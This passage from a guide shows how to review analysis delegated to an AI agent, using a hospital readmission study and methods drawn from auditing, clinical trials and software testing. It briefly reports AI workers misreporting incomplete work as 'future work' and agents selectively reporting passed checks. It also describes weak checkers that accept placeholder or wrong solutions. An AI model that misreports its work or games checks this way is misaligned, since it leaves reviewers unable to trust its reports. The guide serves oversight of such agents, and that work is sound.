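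| Grounds for rejection | The agreed limits on differences in severity, unequal exclusions and short follow-up | The group, before the start |
| Stopping points | After the exclusions; after the comparison group, before any readmission rates | The group, before the start |
| Known answers | 200 hand-read records, with the answers out of the agent's reach | Two clinicians, before the start |
| Data and code | The untouched records and the code that produces every table from them | Original data from the group; code from the agent |
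| Record counts | What happened to all 40,000 records, by reason for exclusion and by group | The agent's code, which a reviewer can rerun |
| Log | Every command, file opened and error | Logging software that the agent cannot edit |
| Abandoned attempts | Every rule, comparison and model tried, with its result | The agent, checked against the log |
| Departures | Each instruction, whether the agent followed it, what it did instead and how many patients that affects | The agent |
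| Open judgement calls | Choices that a competent analyst might have made differently, and their likely effect | The agent |

The log will probably contain patient details. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that in such cases a trusted service could confirm progress without releasing the raw log. That protects privacy but gives the reviewer less to examine. So the hospital group would do better to keep the full log on its own systems and have the reviewer read it there.

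### What not to delegate

The rule that someone must be able to verify every piece precisely would, if applied strictly, rule out the hospital analysis, because nobody can verify the choice of comparison group that way, however the task is split. This seems too strict, since much of the work worth delegating includes a part that nobody can verify precisely. A more workable rule is to delegate the work around the choice and leave the choice to someone who can defend it. The agent could describe several possible comparison groups and the patients each leaves out, and an epidemiologist could pick one before anyone sees the readmission rates.

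If the group has nobody who can make that choice, it should find someone before delegating the analysis. A group that cannot say what would count as failure is not ready to hand over the whole task. Weiss recommends delegating only self-contained tasks that the user already understands well, and assumes the user is an expert who can judge the output. When an expert recognizes good work but cannot yet say what makes it good, Weiss suggests working with the AI in short exchanges until the instructions are clear.

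Actions that nobody can undo should also wait for review. Tomašev and colleagues give the examples of making a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an email outside the organisation. The hospital agent can draft a letter to patients about the programme but should not be able to send it. The group should also keep for itself any task whose main risk would show up only in a log the agent's supplier won't provide, unless a mistake would do little harm. A short, low-stakes job with a predictable result needs none of this paperwork, which would take more effort than it saved.

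## Listing what the result depends on and choosing what to check first

The hospital agent returns more work than anyone will read closely. By the estimates below, checking all six parts of the analysis would take 25 hours. For a reviewer who has 12, the worst use of that time, by the same estimates, is to start with the familiar jobs of looking up the citations and going through the code. To choose better, the reviewer needs a list of what the recommendation depends on and a rough idea of how useful an hour spent checking each item would be.

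### Working back from the recommendation

The reviewer builds the list by working backward from the agent's recommendation to expand the programme. The recommendation is right only if the programme cuts readmissions by at least two percentage points. That holds only if the comparison patients show what would have happened to the programme's patients without it, and if the analysis counts the right patients and the right returns to hospital. Each of these claims depends on others. The comparison, for example, depends on severity scores, which depend on how the wards recorded them. The reviewer follows each branch until it reaches something a person can check directly, something the hospital group supplied itself, or something nobody has supported. A branch can also stop early, at a claim that could be false without changing the recommendation.

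Working backwards from the result also turns up claims it depends on that the report never states, which reading the report from the first page would miss. For example, a patient who dies within 30 days of discharge may never have had the chance to return. If the code counts such patients as "not readmitted", more deaths would make a programme look better, and the report might not mention deaths at all.

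Jarmak recommends a similar list for software. The reviewer names the decision at stake, such as releasing a change, and lists the claims to establish before making that decision. The reviewer then pairs each claim with a check that could prove it wrong, such as a test or a replay of the run, and marks the claims that still need expert judgement. An explanation from the agent counts as evidence only if it makes one of those checks possible. This is engineering advice whose effect nobody has measured, but it takes little effort to follow.

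Each item on the list also needs a status: checked by the reviewer, checked by a tool that the reviewer has examined, or only asserted. An item backed by a passing test suite counts as only asserted until the reviewer has seen what the tests compare. Financial auditors apply a strict version of this to a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors in its books. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 2301* (2010) requires an auditor who wants to rely on a control to test it directly. Finding no errors in the accounts doesn't show that the control works, and asking the staff about it is not enough. Without sufficient evidence, the auditor must assign the maximum level to the risk that the control fails. By the same reasoning, an agent's statement that it "validated all outputs" should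 not change any item's status.

| Part | What the agent could easily leave out | Status when the work arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Studies that found no benefit | A lookup tool the reviewer has tried confirms that they exist; that they support the report's claims is only asserted |
| Code arithmetic | Duplicate records of one hospital stay | Only asserted, since the agent wrote the tests |
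| Exclusion rule | Patients with less than 30 days of records | Only asserted |
| Comparison group | Severity of illness, if the agent matched on age and sex | An epidemiologist chose the design; that the agent followed it is only asserted |
| Definition of readmission | Deaths, and returns to other hospitals | The reviewer has read the wording; whether the data fit it is only asserted |
| Prose against tables | Results that point the other way | Only asserted |

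### Finding what is missing

Finding omissions requires starting from a source outside the finished work. The PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, points out that an auditor can't find unrecorded items by sampling the recorded ones. To look for unrecorded sales, the auditor can start from shipping documents and check whether each shipment has a recorded sale. Similarly, the hospital reviewer can pick patients from the original 40,000 records and check that each one is either in the analysis or excluded for a stated reason.

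The original instructions are another outside source. The reviewer goes through them line by line and finds where the work carries out each one. The agent's own list of departures helps, but the reviewer should make this comparison without relying on it. Greenblatt reports in a post for Redwood Research that when an AI reviewer pointed out a missing piece, the model that did the work often replied that the piece was future work, a documented limitation, or something it had no time for, even though there was no time limit. These excuses often satisfied the AI reviewers. If the report has moved an instruction to "future work", the reviewer records it on the dependency list as not carried out.

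The instructions can have gaps too, as the client's question did in Surge AI's tax example. Groups of experts also miss things when they list possible failures from memory. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) studied two hospital teams in England that mapped how staff prescribed, gave and monitored two antibiotics, then listed what could go wrong. The researchers compared the lists with three years of incident reports. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed.

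Twenty-two incidents is a small number, and staff don't report everything, so the study can't show how much such teams usually miss. It is still a reason to check the list against a record of past failures. For AI work, that record could include the cases Greenblatt and Epoch describe and any errors the hospital group has found in earlier jobs.

### What an hour of checking is worth

Once the list exists, the reviewer can rank its items by

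value per hour = chance of error × chance that review finds it × loss if missed ÷ hours

The product of the first three terms is the expected loss that the check prevents. Losses can be in any unit, such as thousands of dollars, as long as every part uses the same one. For the hospital analysis, suppose the reviewer makes these estimates.

| Part | Chance of error | Loss if missed | Chance review finds it | Hours | Expected loss averted | Value per hour |
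|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of readmission | 0.10 | 300 | 0.90 | 1 | 27 | 27 |
| Exclusion rule | 0.15 | 400 | 0.80 | 3 | 48 | 16 |
| Comparison group | 0.25 | 500 | 0.50 | 8 | 62.5 | 7.8 |
| Prose against tables | 0.10 | 50 | 0.90 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Code arithmetic | 0.05 | 200 | 0.50 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Citations | 0.02 | 5 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Checking the top three parts takes 12 hours and reduces expected loss by 137.5 units. Spending the same 12 hours on the citations and the code would reduce it by about 5. Checking everything would reduce it by 147, so the second half of a full review adds less than 10 units.

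The comparison group is the part most likely to be wrong and the most harmful if it is, but it ranks third because checking it is slow and catches only half of the errors. Citations rank last because a bad one would rarely matter, even though a reviewer would almost certainly find it. In other work, such as a literature review, the result can depend on the citations, and the same rule could put them first.

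It is practical to check the definition first because other parts of the result depend on it. If the definition is wrong, the agent has to recount the readmissions, and any time the reviewer has spent checking the old totals is partly wasted.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The rule assumes that the losses from separate errors add up. They may overlap, because a bad exclusion rule and a bad comparison group could each lead to the same mistaken expansion, and adding the losses would then count that expansion twice. On these estimates, both parts are wrong about 4% of the time if the errors are independent, so the overlap is small. But errors can also combine to do harm that neither would do alone, and the rule can miss that harm entirely, as the auditors' idea of materiality shows below.

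The rule also assumes that fixing an error takes no effort. If building a new comparison group takes effort equivalent to 100 units, finding a bad one saves 400 instead of 500, and the value of the check falls from 7.8 to 6.25 per hour, which doesn't change the order. The adjustment matters more for minor parts, because an error is not worth finding if fixing it would be worse than leaving it. The rule also omits false alarms, which may be common on fuzzy parts, where a reviewer can object to a reasonable choice.

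A simple ranking can go wrong when a check is useful only if completed. A reviewer with nine hours who worked down the table would check the definition and the exclusion rule, have too little time left for the comparison group, and move on to the prose and the citations, averting about 80 units. Checking the definition and the comparison group instead would avert 89.5. It is usually better still to split up the long check. An hour spent comparing the severity of illness in the two groups might by itself find 20% of bad comparison groups, which would avert 25 units and rank second in the table. The other seven hours would avert about 5.4 units each.

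### Varying the guesses

The probabilities in the table are guesses, so the next table shows the value per hour if the chance of error is half or double the estimate.

| Part | Chance halved | Original guess | Chance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of readmission | 13.5 | 27 | 54 |
| Exclusion rule | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Comparison group | 3.9 | 7.8 | 15.6 |
| Prose against tables | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9 |
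| Code arithmetic | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Citations | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The order of the top four is uncertain, but all of them stay ahead of the code and the citations. The chance of an arithmetic error would have to be 78% for checking the code to be worth as much per hour as checking the comparison group. Errors in the other estimates could also narrow the gap, but to close it, the reviewer would have to overrate the comparison group and underrate the code by a factor of about four each. So the reviewer doesn't need to settle whether the exclusion rule has a 15% or a 20% chance of being wrong. The prose check takes only an hour and is probably worth doing whenever the reviewer has the time.

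Early results should change the reviewer's estimate of how likely the remaining parts are to be wrong. Suppose half of all such jobs are careful, with a 5% chance of error in each part, and half are sloppy, with a 25% chance. Before any checking, each part has a 15% chance of being wrong. If the reviewer finds an error in one part, the job is probably sloppy, and the chance for each remaining part rises to about 22%. Similarly, under PCAOB's sampling standard, auditors who find more errors than they assumed when planning should revise their risk assessments and consider changing the other tests.

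The reviewer should also keep some time for parts that rank low. If nobody looks at the code, nobody will find out whether the 5% figure was wrong. The PCAOB requires auditors to include some unpredictable procedures, and one of its examples is testing accounts they would otherwise skip because the amount or the assessed risk is low. For the hospital group, moving one of the 12 hours from the comparison group to the code would lose about 8 of the 137.5 units, or less if the last hour on the comparison group is the least productive. That loss seems reasonable in exchange for some protection against a bad ranking.

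### How auditors set the effort

Auditors have a formal model for deciding how hard to look. PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) defines audit risk as the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. It depends on how prone an item is to error (inherent risk), on the chance that the company's controls miss the error (control risk), and on the chance that the auditor's own procedures miss it too (detection risk). The standard gives no formula, but the model is often written as a product:

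audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement* describes the first two terms in this way.

The 5% chance of an error in the code arithmetic may combine two estimates. For example, errors might occur in 25% of such jobs, and the agent's tests might catch 80% of them. A reviewer who has not examined the tests has no basis for assuming the 80%. Without that assumption, the chance of error is 25%, and the value of checking the code rises from 0.5 to 2.5 per hour. That is still below the value of checking the prose, but it may justify a short look at what the tests check, which would take much less time than going through the code.

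Auditors also use the model in reverse, deciding how much audit risk is acceptable and then working out how low the detection risk has to be. If the hospital group wanted no more than a 5% chance of an undiscovered error in any one part, its review would have to find at least 80% of bad comparison groups, but the planned check finds 50%. The ranking rule would not have revealed this shortfall, because it ranks the checks however few hours are available. But a uniform 5% limit requires equal effort on the definition and the prose, which are equally likely to be wrong, even though a wrong definition costs six times as much as an error in the prose.

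Auditors use materiality to judge whether an error is large enough to matter. PCAOB's *AS 2105* (2010), following the US Supreme Court, defines a fact as material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly altering the available information. The auditor turns this into an amount of money for the financial statements as a whole. The auditor then sets a lower limit for each account, called tolerable misstatement, because several small errors can add up to a material one.

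Suppose the agent reports that the programme cuts readmissions by 3.0 percentage points, and the group requires 2.0. A single error of 0.4 points would not change the decision. But if the exclusion rule, the comparison group and the definition each overstated the reduction by 0.4 points, the true figure would be 1.8. A reviewer who judged each error alone would conclude that it could not change the decision, and so would check none of them. With three parts that could be wrong, the group would need to keep each error to about 0.3 points.

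A small error can also matter because of what it concerns. The PCAOB gives the example of a conflict of interest, which might make an investor care about a smaller amount. In the hospital analysis, misclassifying 30 of 40,000 patients would hardly change the overall rate, but the group would want to know about the error if all 30 had died soon after discharge.

The PCAOB's sampling standard suggests that auditors examine every item in which an error could alone exceed the tolerable amount, and sample from the rest. The exclusion rule is such an item, a single decision that the agent applied to 40,000 records. A random sample of records would show whether the agent applied the rule consistently, but not whether the rule was good.

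### What full checking found in clinical trials

Clinical trials used to rely heavily on source data verification, in which staff compare the trial's data with the original medical records. This can account for up to 30% of a trial's cost. The international guideline, *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (European Medicines Agency, 2026), now calls for monitoring plans that focus on aspects critical to quality, and it allows monitors to check a sample of the data against the source. Under the guideline, the organisation responsible for a trial judges each risk by its likelihood, its impact and how detectable the harm would be. One trial described in *Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan* put adverse events, the primary endpoint and informed consent in its highest category, secondary endpoints in the next, and all other data in the lowest.

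*Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of treatments for severe COVID-19 in 1,111 patients. The trial relied on a short daily checklist and central monitoring, with no source verification during enrollment. After the treatment arms had closed, one of the funders required verification, and staff went through the records of 333 patients.

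They checked 340,532 data fields and changed 1,234 of them, or 0.36%. No patient's outcome category (death, recovery or neither) changed. The recorded day of recovery changed in nine cases, by a median of two days, and the check found two adverse events that the trial had missed. None of the trial's conclusions changed. The work took 61,073 person-hours and cost $6.1 million, or about 50 hours and $4,900 for each corrected field.

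Some authors helped run the trial and had reason to want its method to look good, although the counts leave little room for interpretation. The trial's data were also recorded with unusual care the first time, so the result does not show that careless data can go unchecked. For the hospital group, the more important limit is that source verification shows whether the data match the records, but not whether the comparison is fair. This trial made its comparison fair by assigning patients to treatments at random. The hospital programme did not, so its largest risk would remain even if the agent's table matched all 40,000 records perfectly.

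Focusing on high-risk areas works only if people can identify them. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018), in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, tested whether trial teams could do this in three large cancer trials. The teams scored hospitals on warning signs such as late data and departures from the protocol, then chose which to visit first. The researchers matched each chosen hospital with a similar one that had raised fewer concerns, making 42 pairs, and sent monitors to both hospitals in each pair.

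The visits turned up at least one new major or critical problem at 88% of the high-priority hospitals and 81% of the low-priority ones. The difference of 7 points could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −8 to 23). Many of the problems concerned "re-consent", asking patients to sign again after a minor change in the information they were given. Before anyone had seen the results, a review committee recommended a second analysis that excluded these problems. In that analysis the figures were 86% and 60%, a clear difference. So the warning signs had some predictive value, but even in the second analysis most of the low-priority hospitals had a serious problem.

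The problems were mostly about consent, and none suggested a systemic threat to a trial's results, so "serious" here does not mean anyone would have reached a wrong conclusion. Hospitals in a trial are also more alike than the parts of an analysis, which probably makes them harder to rank. Still, the trial teams knew their hospitals well, and their ranking was weak. They could have learned this only by visiting hospitals they would normally have skipped, which is a good reason to keep that hour for the code.

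### Why scores from one to ten are a poor substitute

Many organisations rank risks without estimating probabilities or losses. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways a process could fail and scores each one, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number. This resembles the ranking rule, but Shebl and colleagues argue that the multiplication is invalid.

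The scores are ordinal, so a severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose failure A has severity 2 and likelihood 5, and failure B has severity 4 and likelihood 3. Ignoring detection, their products are 10 and 12, so B has priority. If the team had labelled B's severity 3 instead of 4, B would still be the more severe failure, but its product would be 9 and A would have priority. The priority changes because of the labels, even though the team's beliefs about the failures are the same.

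Shebl and colleagues cite further problems from earlier work by Bowles. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as a product. With severity listed first and frequency second, scores of 3, 8 and 8 give the same product, 192, as scores of 8, 3 and 8, although a frequent minor failure and a rare severe one may call for different responses. Raising severity by one point increases the first product to 256 but the second only to 216. Bowles also argues that comparing the products generally makes no sense without costs to establish how much a point on one scale is worth on another.

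The ranking rule avoids this objection because its inputs are quantities. A 10% chance is twice a 5% chance, a loss of 400 is twice a loss of 200, and the product is an expected loss. But this holds only if the reviewer means the numbers literally. Someone who writes 0.25 to mean "fairly likely" is scoring with labels again. The guesses may also be inaccurate. In the antibiotic study, the teams' likelihood scores had little relation to how often staff had reported the same failures, though under-reporting could explain part of that.

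The two methods also treat detection in opposite ways. A failure that is hard to detect gets a higher risk priority number, but an error that review is unlikely to find gets a lower value per hour. This is because the risk priority number measures how dangerous a failure is under the existing safeguards, while the value per hour measures what another hour of checking would achieve. A reviewer needs to know both. For example, the comparison group would still carry 62.5 units of expected loss after its eight hours of review, about two-thirds of the total left after the 12-hour plan, but repeating the same check would probably find few of the errors it missed the first time. It would be better to look for a different test that a bad comparison group would be likely to fail.

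## Designing tests that wrong work would fail

Before running a test, a reviewer can ask how the part being tested could fail and whether that failure would change the result. If healthier patients joined the hospital programme, the agent's code would still run and its totals would still agree, so neither result is evidence that this didn't happen. The reviewer has to check whether the result would change for each way the part could fail.

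The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo has built an account of evidence on this idea. *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence* (Mayo, 2004) argues that a result is a good indication that an error is absent if the test didn't detect the error but very probably would have if it were present. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) sets two conditions for a claim to pass a severe test: the claim must agree with the data, and it must be very probable that it would have agreed less well if it were false. Many routine checks on delegated work meet only the first condition. Effort doesn't make up for this, since a reviewer could spend a day rereading the code and leave the comparison group untested.

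A test also needs to rule out more than one alternative. In an example Mayo discusses, a single white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so strongly favours "90% of swans are white" over it. But the swan hardly tests the 90% claim, because it does little to rule out other percentages, such as 60%. Similarly, a recount that rules out an arithmetic slip doesn't show whether the programme works or healthier patients joined it.

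The swan comes from van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, whom Mayo is criticising. They hold that once the data are collected, the strength of the evidence depends only on how probable the data are under the competing hypotheses. Mayo replies that someone who searches through many analyses for a good fit is likely to find one even if the claim is false. A reviewer has the same problem when an agent runs ten checks and reports only the seven it passed. The chance that wrong work passes, in the Bayes calculation from the first section, must then account for the agent's freedom to choose what to report. Choosing the tests before seeing any results mostly avoids the problem.

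### Epoch's token budget

In the Epoch trial described by Hong and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra reported as a finding that 22% of runs went unanswered. The models may have been unable to do the task, or they may have hit the output cap Astra had set.

Rerunning the code would apply the same cap and leave roughly 22% of runs unanswered under either explanation. Recounting the failures in the logs would also give 22%. Both checks would confirm the number, and a reader could easily take that as support for the agent's explanation of it.

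A better test is to repeat the failed runs with a cap several times as high. Most of them should now finish if the cap caused the failures, and most should still return nothing if the models were stuck. Checking where the failed runs stopped is quicker but less conclusive. If nearly all of them stopped exactly at the cap, the cap is the likely cause, although a model going in circles would stop there too. The agent could have avoided the problem by first trying the cap on a few questions that the models were known to answer correctly when the cap was high enough.

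### Cases with known answers

The hospital group has 200 records that two clinicians read before the agent started. The reviewer compares the clinicians' answers with the labels the agent's code gave the same records, then opens every record where they differ. This would probably reveal a definition that counts a transfer between wards as a readmission. It would not reveal a missed return to a hospital outside the group if that return appears in neither the agent's data nor the clinicians' files, because a comparison with known answers can't expose an error that their source shares.

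The right answer for the comparison group is unknown, but a reviewer can create data with a known answer. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that writes checkers for agents' tasks, gives an example. An agent had to write a program that uses ultrasonic signals to locate damage on a plate 40 centimetres square. It started with a placeholder program that always answered with the centre of the plate. One AI-written checker tested only the form of the answer, such as whether it was a point on the plate, so it accepted the placeholder.

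Veritas wrote a checker that could test answers without anyone knowing where any real damage was. It added artificial damage to the signals at three chosen points and required an answer within 3 centimetres of each. The points were 5.7 centimetres from the centre, so the placeholder failed at the first one. The reference solution found all three.

The hospital reviewer can do the same with a copy of the records. Suppose 15% of patients return within 30 days. The reviewer ignores who joined the programme, gives a random half of the patients an invented "programme" label, and deletes one in five of the labelled patients' readmissions. The agent's code should report a reduction of about three percentage points. In a second copy, the reviewer deletes nothing but gives the label more often to patients with low severity scores. The true effect is zero, so if the code reports a benefit, its method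 doesn't adjust properly for severity.

The second copy tests adjustment only for recorded differences. But patients with family at home may be more likely to join and less likely to return, and the hospital may never have recorded who has family at home.

### Negative controls

A negative control can reveal differences that nobody recorded. The reviewer repeats the comparison on an outcome that the programme cannot affect. If the programme still seems to have an effect, something else must be producing it.

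*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study of flu vaccination in older people. Vaccination was associated with fewer hospital visits during the flu season, but the association was virtually the same before the season began. A flu vaccine can't prevent much flu when there is little flu about, so the vaccinated people were probably already healthier.

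Suppose hospital patients join the programme before they go home, and it first contacts them by phone on their fourth day home. The programme can't have prevented returns during the first three days. The agent compared 10,000 programme patients with 10,000 others and found that 12% of the programme patients and 15% of the others returned within 30 days, a reduction of 3.0 points. In the first three days, 2.4% of the programme patients and 3.0% of the others returned. The programme patients' rate was already a fifth lower before anyone had called them, the same relative difference as over the full 30 days. Existing differences between the two groups could therefore account for the entire apparent benefit.

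With groups this large, chance alone would produce an early gap of that size only about one time in a hundred. If each group had only 500 patients, random variation would usually hide such a gap, so finding none would be weak evidence that the groups were alike.

The control outcome must also be open to the same bias as the main result. Traffic injuries are a poor choice because, although the programme can't prevent them, they have little to do with how ill a patient was and might be equally common in two badly matched groups. Hospital admissions in the previous year are also a poor choice if the agent matched patients on them, because the groups will then have similar admissions whatever else is wrong. The guidance paper *Negative controls and how to use them* recommends that researchers state the suspected sources of bias and its expected direction in advance.

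Even a well-chosen control can mislead. According to *Negative controls*, an unexpected effect may come from measurement error or missing data rather than from the bias the reviewer suspects. Two biases can also cancel, since programme patients might be healthier but live closer to the hospital and return more readily with minor complaints. A failed control is therefore a strong reason to investigate the comparison group, but subtracting the early gap from the main result would not reliably correct that result.

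### Changing the input in a known way

Even when nobody knows the right output, people sometimes know how it should change when the input changes. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) uses the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a network. Its answer is hard to check on a large network, but if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program gives two different distances, at least one is wrong. A rule like this, connecting changes in input to changes in output, is called a metamorphic relation.

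Chen and colleagues also use correct answers to find further tests. In one example, a program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 for 25 and correctly reports that it is in sixth place. The program has a fault that makes it skip one number whenever it moves to the upper part of a list, but the fault does not change the result of this search. Searching for the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, exposes the fault because the program reports that neither is in the list.

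Shuffling the records should not change the hospital code's output, and duplicating every record should leave the rates the same. Extending the readmission window from 30 to 60 days should never reduce the number of patients readmitted. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that relations like these let software run huge numbers of tests without anyone checking individual answers.

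A relation that sounds right may be false. For example, swapping the labels on the two groups can change the size of the reported effect as well as its sign, even if the analysis contains no error. This can happen if the agent matched each programme patient with a similar outsider. The swapped analysis looks for a similar programme patient for each outsider instead, so it may estimate the effect for a different set of patients.

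Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, measured how well metamorphic relations find errors in AI-written optimisation models. These models are sets of equations that might, for example, find the cheapest delivery plan. Every correct model must satisfy the relations they derived. For instance, raising the budget can't make the best plan worse, and swapping all the data for two interchangeable products can't change the total. On 326 models known to be correct, the tests raised no false alarms. They caught 56.1% of the main kinds of error that the researchers introduced. They also caught 40.4% of the errors that left the final number correct, which checking against an answer key would miss.

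Li and Hai also proved that such tests cannot detect some errors. A model that consistently uses one quantity in the wrong units still responds in the right direction to every test that changes one quantity at a time, and only certain swaps can expose the error. The tests also miss an unnecessary limit that never takes effect in any tested case. Similarly, in the hospital analysis, a definition that counts only returns to the same hospital would satisfy all three relations above.

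Avoiding false alarms depends on reading the task correctly. On one benchmark, where a language model did that reading, Li and Hai examined the flagged models whose final number was right. They traced only 23.2% of the flags to real structural defects. Most of the others came from misreading the task, such as misclassifying a quantity. A reviewer should therefore check the assumption behind a relation before sending the work back.

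### Extreme and boundary cases

Extreme inputs are useful because the right answer is often obvious. If the reviewer changes a copy of the records so that nobody returns to hospital, the code should report a rate of zero in both groups. If the programme group is empty, the code should stop with an error, since any number it reported would be meaningless.

The correct result is harder to predict when an extreme change might legitimately make no difference. Li and Hai tested an earlier method that pushed a limit in a model to an extreme value and flagged the model if its answer moved by less than 5%. The method flagged 54.9% of the correct models. A delivery firm with far more trucks than it needs can lose many of them without its costs changing, so an unchanged answer may be right. The reviewer should use only extremes for which the task determines the correct result.

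Boundary cases test the points where one rule stops applying and another starts. For the hospital, the reviewer could invent ten patients, including one who returns on day 30, one who returns on day 31, one who transfers to another hospital on the day of discharge and one who dies at home on day five. The reviewer writes down how the agreed definition classifies each one, then runs the code on them. This takes less than an hour and often reveals that the definition is unclear. It only tests boundaries that someone thought of, and it can't show whether the two real groups are alike.

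### Reaching one number by another route

A reviewer can also recompute a number the recommendation depends on, using a method that avoids the suspected error. A second program that recounts the agent's table would check the arithmetic but use the same comparison group, whereas the nurses' call log is independent of both.

By the agent's figures, the programme prevented 300 readmissions among 10,000 patients, or 3.0%. Suppose the call log shows that nurses reached only 2,000 of those patients. At the comparison group's rate of 15%, these 2,000 would have had about 300 readmissions without the programme. If the programme works through the calls, the calls must have prevented every one of those readmissions, which is very hard to believe.

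If the nurses had reached 8,000 patients, about 1,200 would have returned without the calls, and the calls would have had to prevent one in four of those returns. That is possible, so the same calculation would give much weaker evidence about the comparison group. A rough estimate is good enough if wrong work would miss it by more than the estimate's margin of error. In the first case, the conclusion still holds if the patients reached were somewhat sicker than average, but not if most of the benefit came from something else, such as a medicine review before discharge.

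Two results can agree because they share a source. If the hospital's billing data and the agent's count both come from the same discharge codes, an error in the codes would affect both, so a match between them wouldn't rule out that error.

### Changing a doubtful choice

When several choices are defensible, the reviewer can have the agent rerun the analysis with each one and check whether the conclusion changes. The hospital group needs a reduction of at least 2.0 points to justify expanding the programme. The results might look like this.

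| Version of the analysis | Reduction in readmissions |
|---|---|
| As delivered | 3.0 points |
| Records with missing fields kept in | 2.7 points |
| 31 December discharges left out | 2.9 points |
| Patients also matched on severity | 1.1 points |

The first two changes make little difference to the decision, but the third reverses it, so someone has to decide how far to trust the severity scores before the group can rely on the recommendation. The original result could still be right, because the scores may be too messy to use.

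If all four versions had stayed above 2.0, the result would have been less reassuring than it seemed, because they all use the same patients and an unrecorded difference between the groups could inflate every version. The reviewer should also choose the versions in advance, because an agent that chooses its own may choose ones that agree.

### Questions with predictable answers

A reviewer can also test work by asking for a result they can roughly predict. In the blog post *Stochastic Blackbox*, Park (2026), a doctoral student at MIT, describes learning to do this with interns when there was no time to read all their code. Park would ask how things looked under another scenario, often already knowing roughly what the answer should be, and now does the same with coding agents. Park also checks intermediate results and becomes suspicious when a score looks too good, since this often means that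 information about the answers has leaked into the system being tested.

A clinician reviewing the hospital work would expect patients with heart failure to return more often than patients who had planned knee surgery. If the agent's data show the opposite, the agent may have linked diagnoses to the wrong patients. The reviewer should write down the prediction before asking the agent and not mention it in the question, so that the agent can't simply agree. Requiring the code that produced the answer also helps, because an agent can write a plausible reply without calculating anything.

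*Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) automates a version of this for AI explanations of code repairs. The method asks the model a series of follow-up questions, as in an oral exam, and compares its replies with those a consistent explanation would require. Contradictions are more likely when the original explanation was wrong.

These questions take little effort, but many wrong analyses would still produce the right answers. The heart failure prediction would hold even if the comparison group were badly chosen. The reviewer's expectation may also be wrong, so a surprising answer is a reason to look at the records before deciding whether to reject the work.

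### Breaking the work on purpose

So far, the reviewer has only reasoned about which errors each test would catch. Damaging a copy of the work and running the test on it is a more direct check. The reviewer should also make a few harmless changes to other copies, such as renaming a column and updating the code to match. A useful test should fail the damaged copies and pass the others.

The hospital reviewer could prepare four damaged copies. This is how four of the tests would probably do.

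| Planted fault | Agent's own tests | 200 hand-read records | Returns before the first call | Doubling every record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthier patients in the programme group | Miss | Miss | Catch | Miss |
| Only returns to the same hospital count | Miss | Catch | Catch, if programme patients more often go elsewhere | Miss |
| Patients with only two weeks of records stay in | Miss | Catch | Miss | Miss |
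| Rates divided by a fixed number of patients | Miss | Miss | Miss | Catch |

The early-returns control misses the third fault because two weeks of records are enough to show what happened in the first three days. The hand-read records miss the fourth because the code labels every patient correctly and goes wrong only afterwards. If no test caught a fault in actual runs, the reviewer would need another test for it.

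Zhang and colleagues used this approach to audit six benchmarks' official checkers, which are the programs and AI judges that decide whether an agent has completed a task. For some benchmarks, they built "near-misses", which fall just short of a correct solution and should fail, and "equivalents", which differ harmlessly from the reference and should pass.

Agents' Last Exam audited the checkers for 82 tasks. An AI auditor read each checker's source code and reported 723 suspected defects, of which 158 survived a second AI agent's attempt to refute them. The researchers then built and ran counterexamples for 70 suspected defects and confirmed 36, spread over 27 tasks. In each of those tasks, the checker accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. Only two of the 70 turned out not to be defects, but 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in the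 researchers' setup, so the true number of defective checkers may be higher than 27.

One checker was supposed to confirm that a program had assigned transactions to the right customers. It compared five totals and gave full marks even when the program assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Another checker, for a survival analysis, accepted a solution that replaced the patients' survival times with random numbers. Similar errors could pass a review of the hospital report, where the totals agree but nobody has looked at what they describe.

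The researchers audited a programming benchmark called DeepSWE by removing one block of changes at a time from correct patches. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete patch still received full marks, even though Zhang and colleagues considered these hand-written checkers the strongest they examined. The researchers also tested their AI auditor on two checkers. It reported no defects in one written to be correct and found a defect they had planted in the other, but two cases are only a basic check.

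Before concluding that a test is weak because it missed a planted fault, the reviewer has to confirm that the fault changes something the task requires. When the researchers removed single lines from the DeepSWE patches, the patches still received full marks on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the missing line was only a comment or documentation. On Terminal-Bench, another benchmark, 44 of 133 altered solutions passed the official tests, and 34 of those 44 met every requirement of the task.

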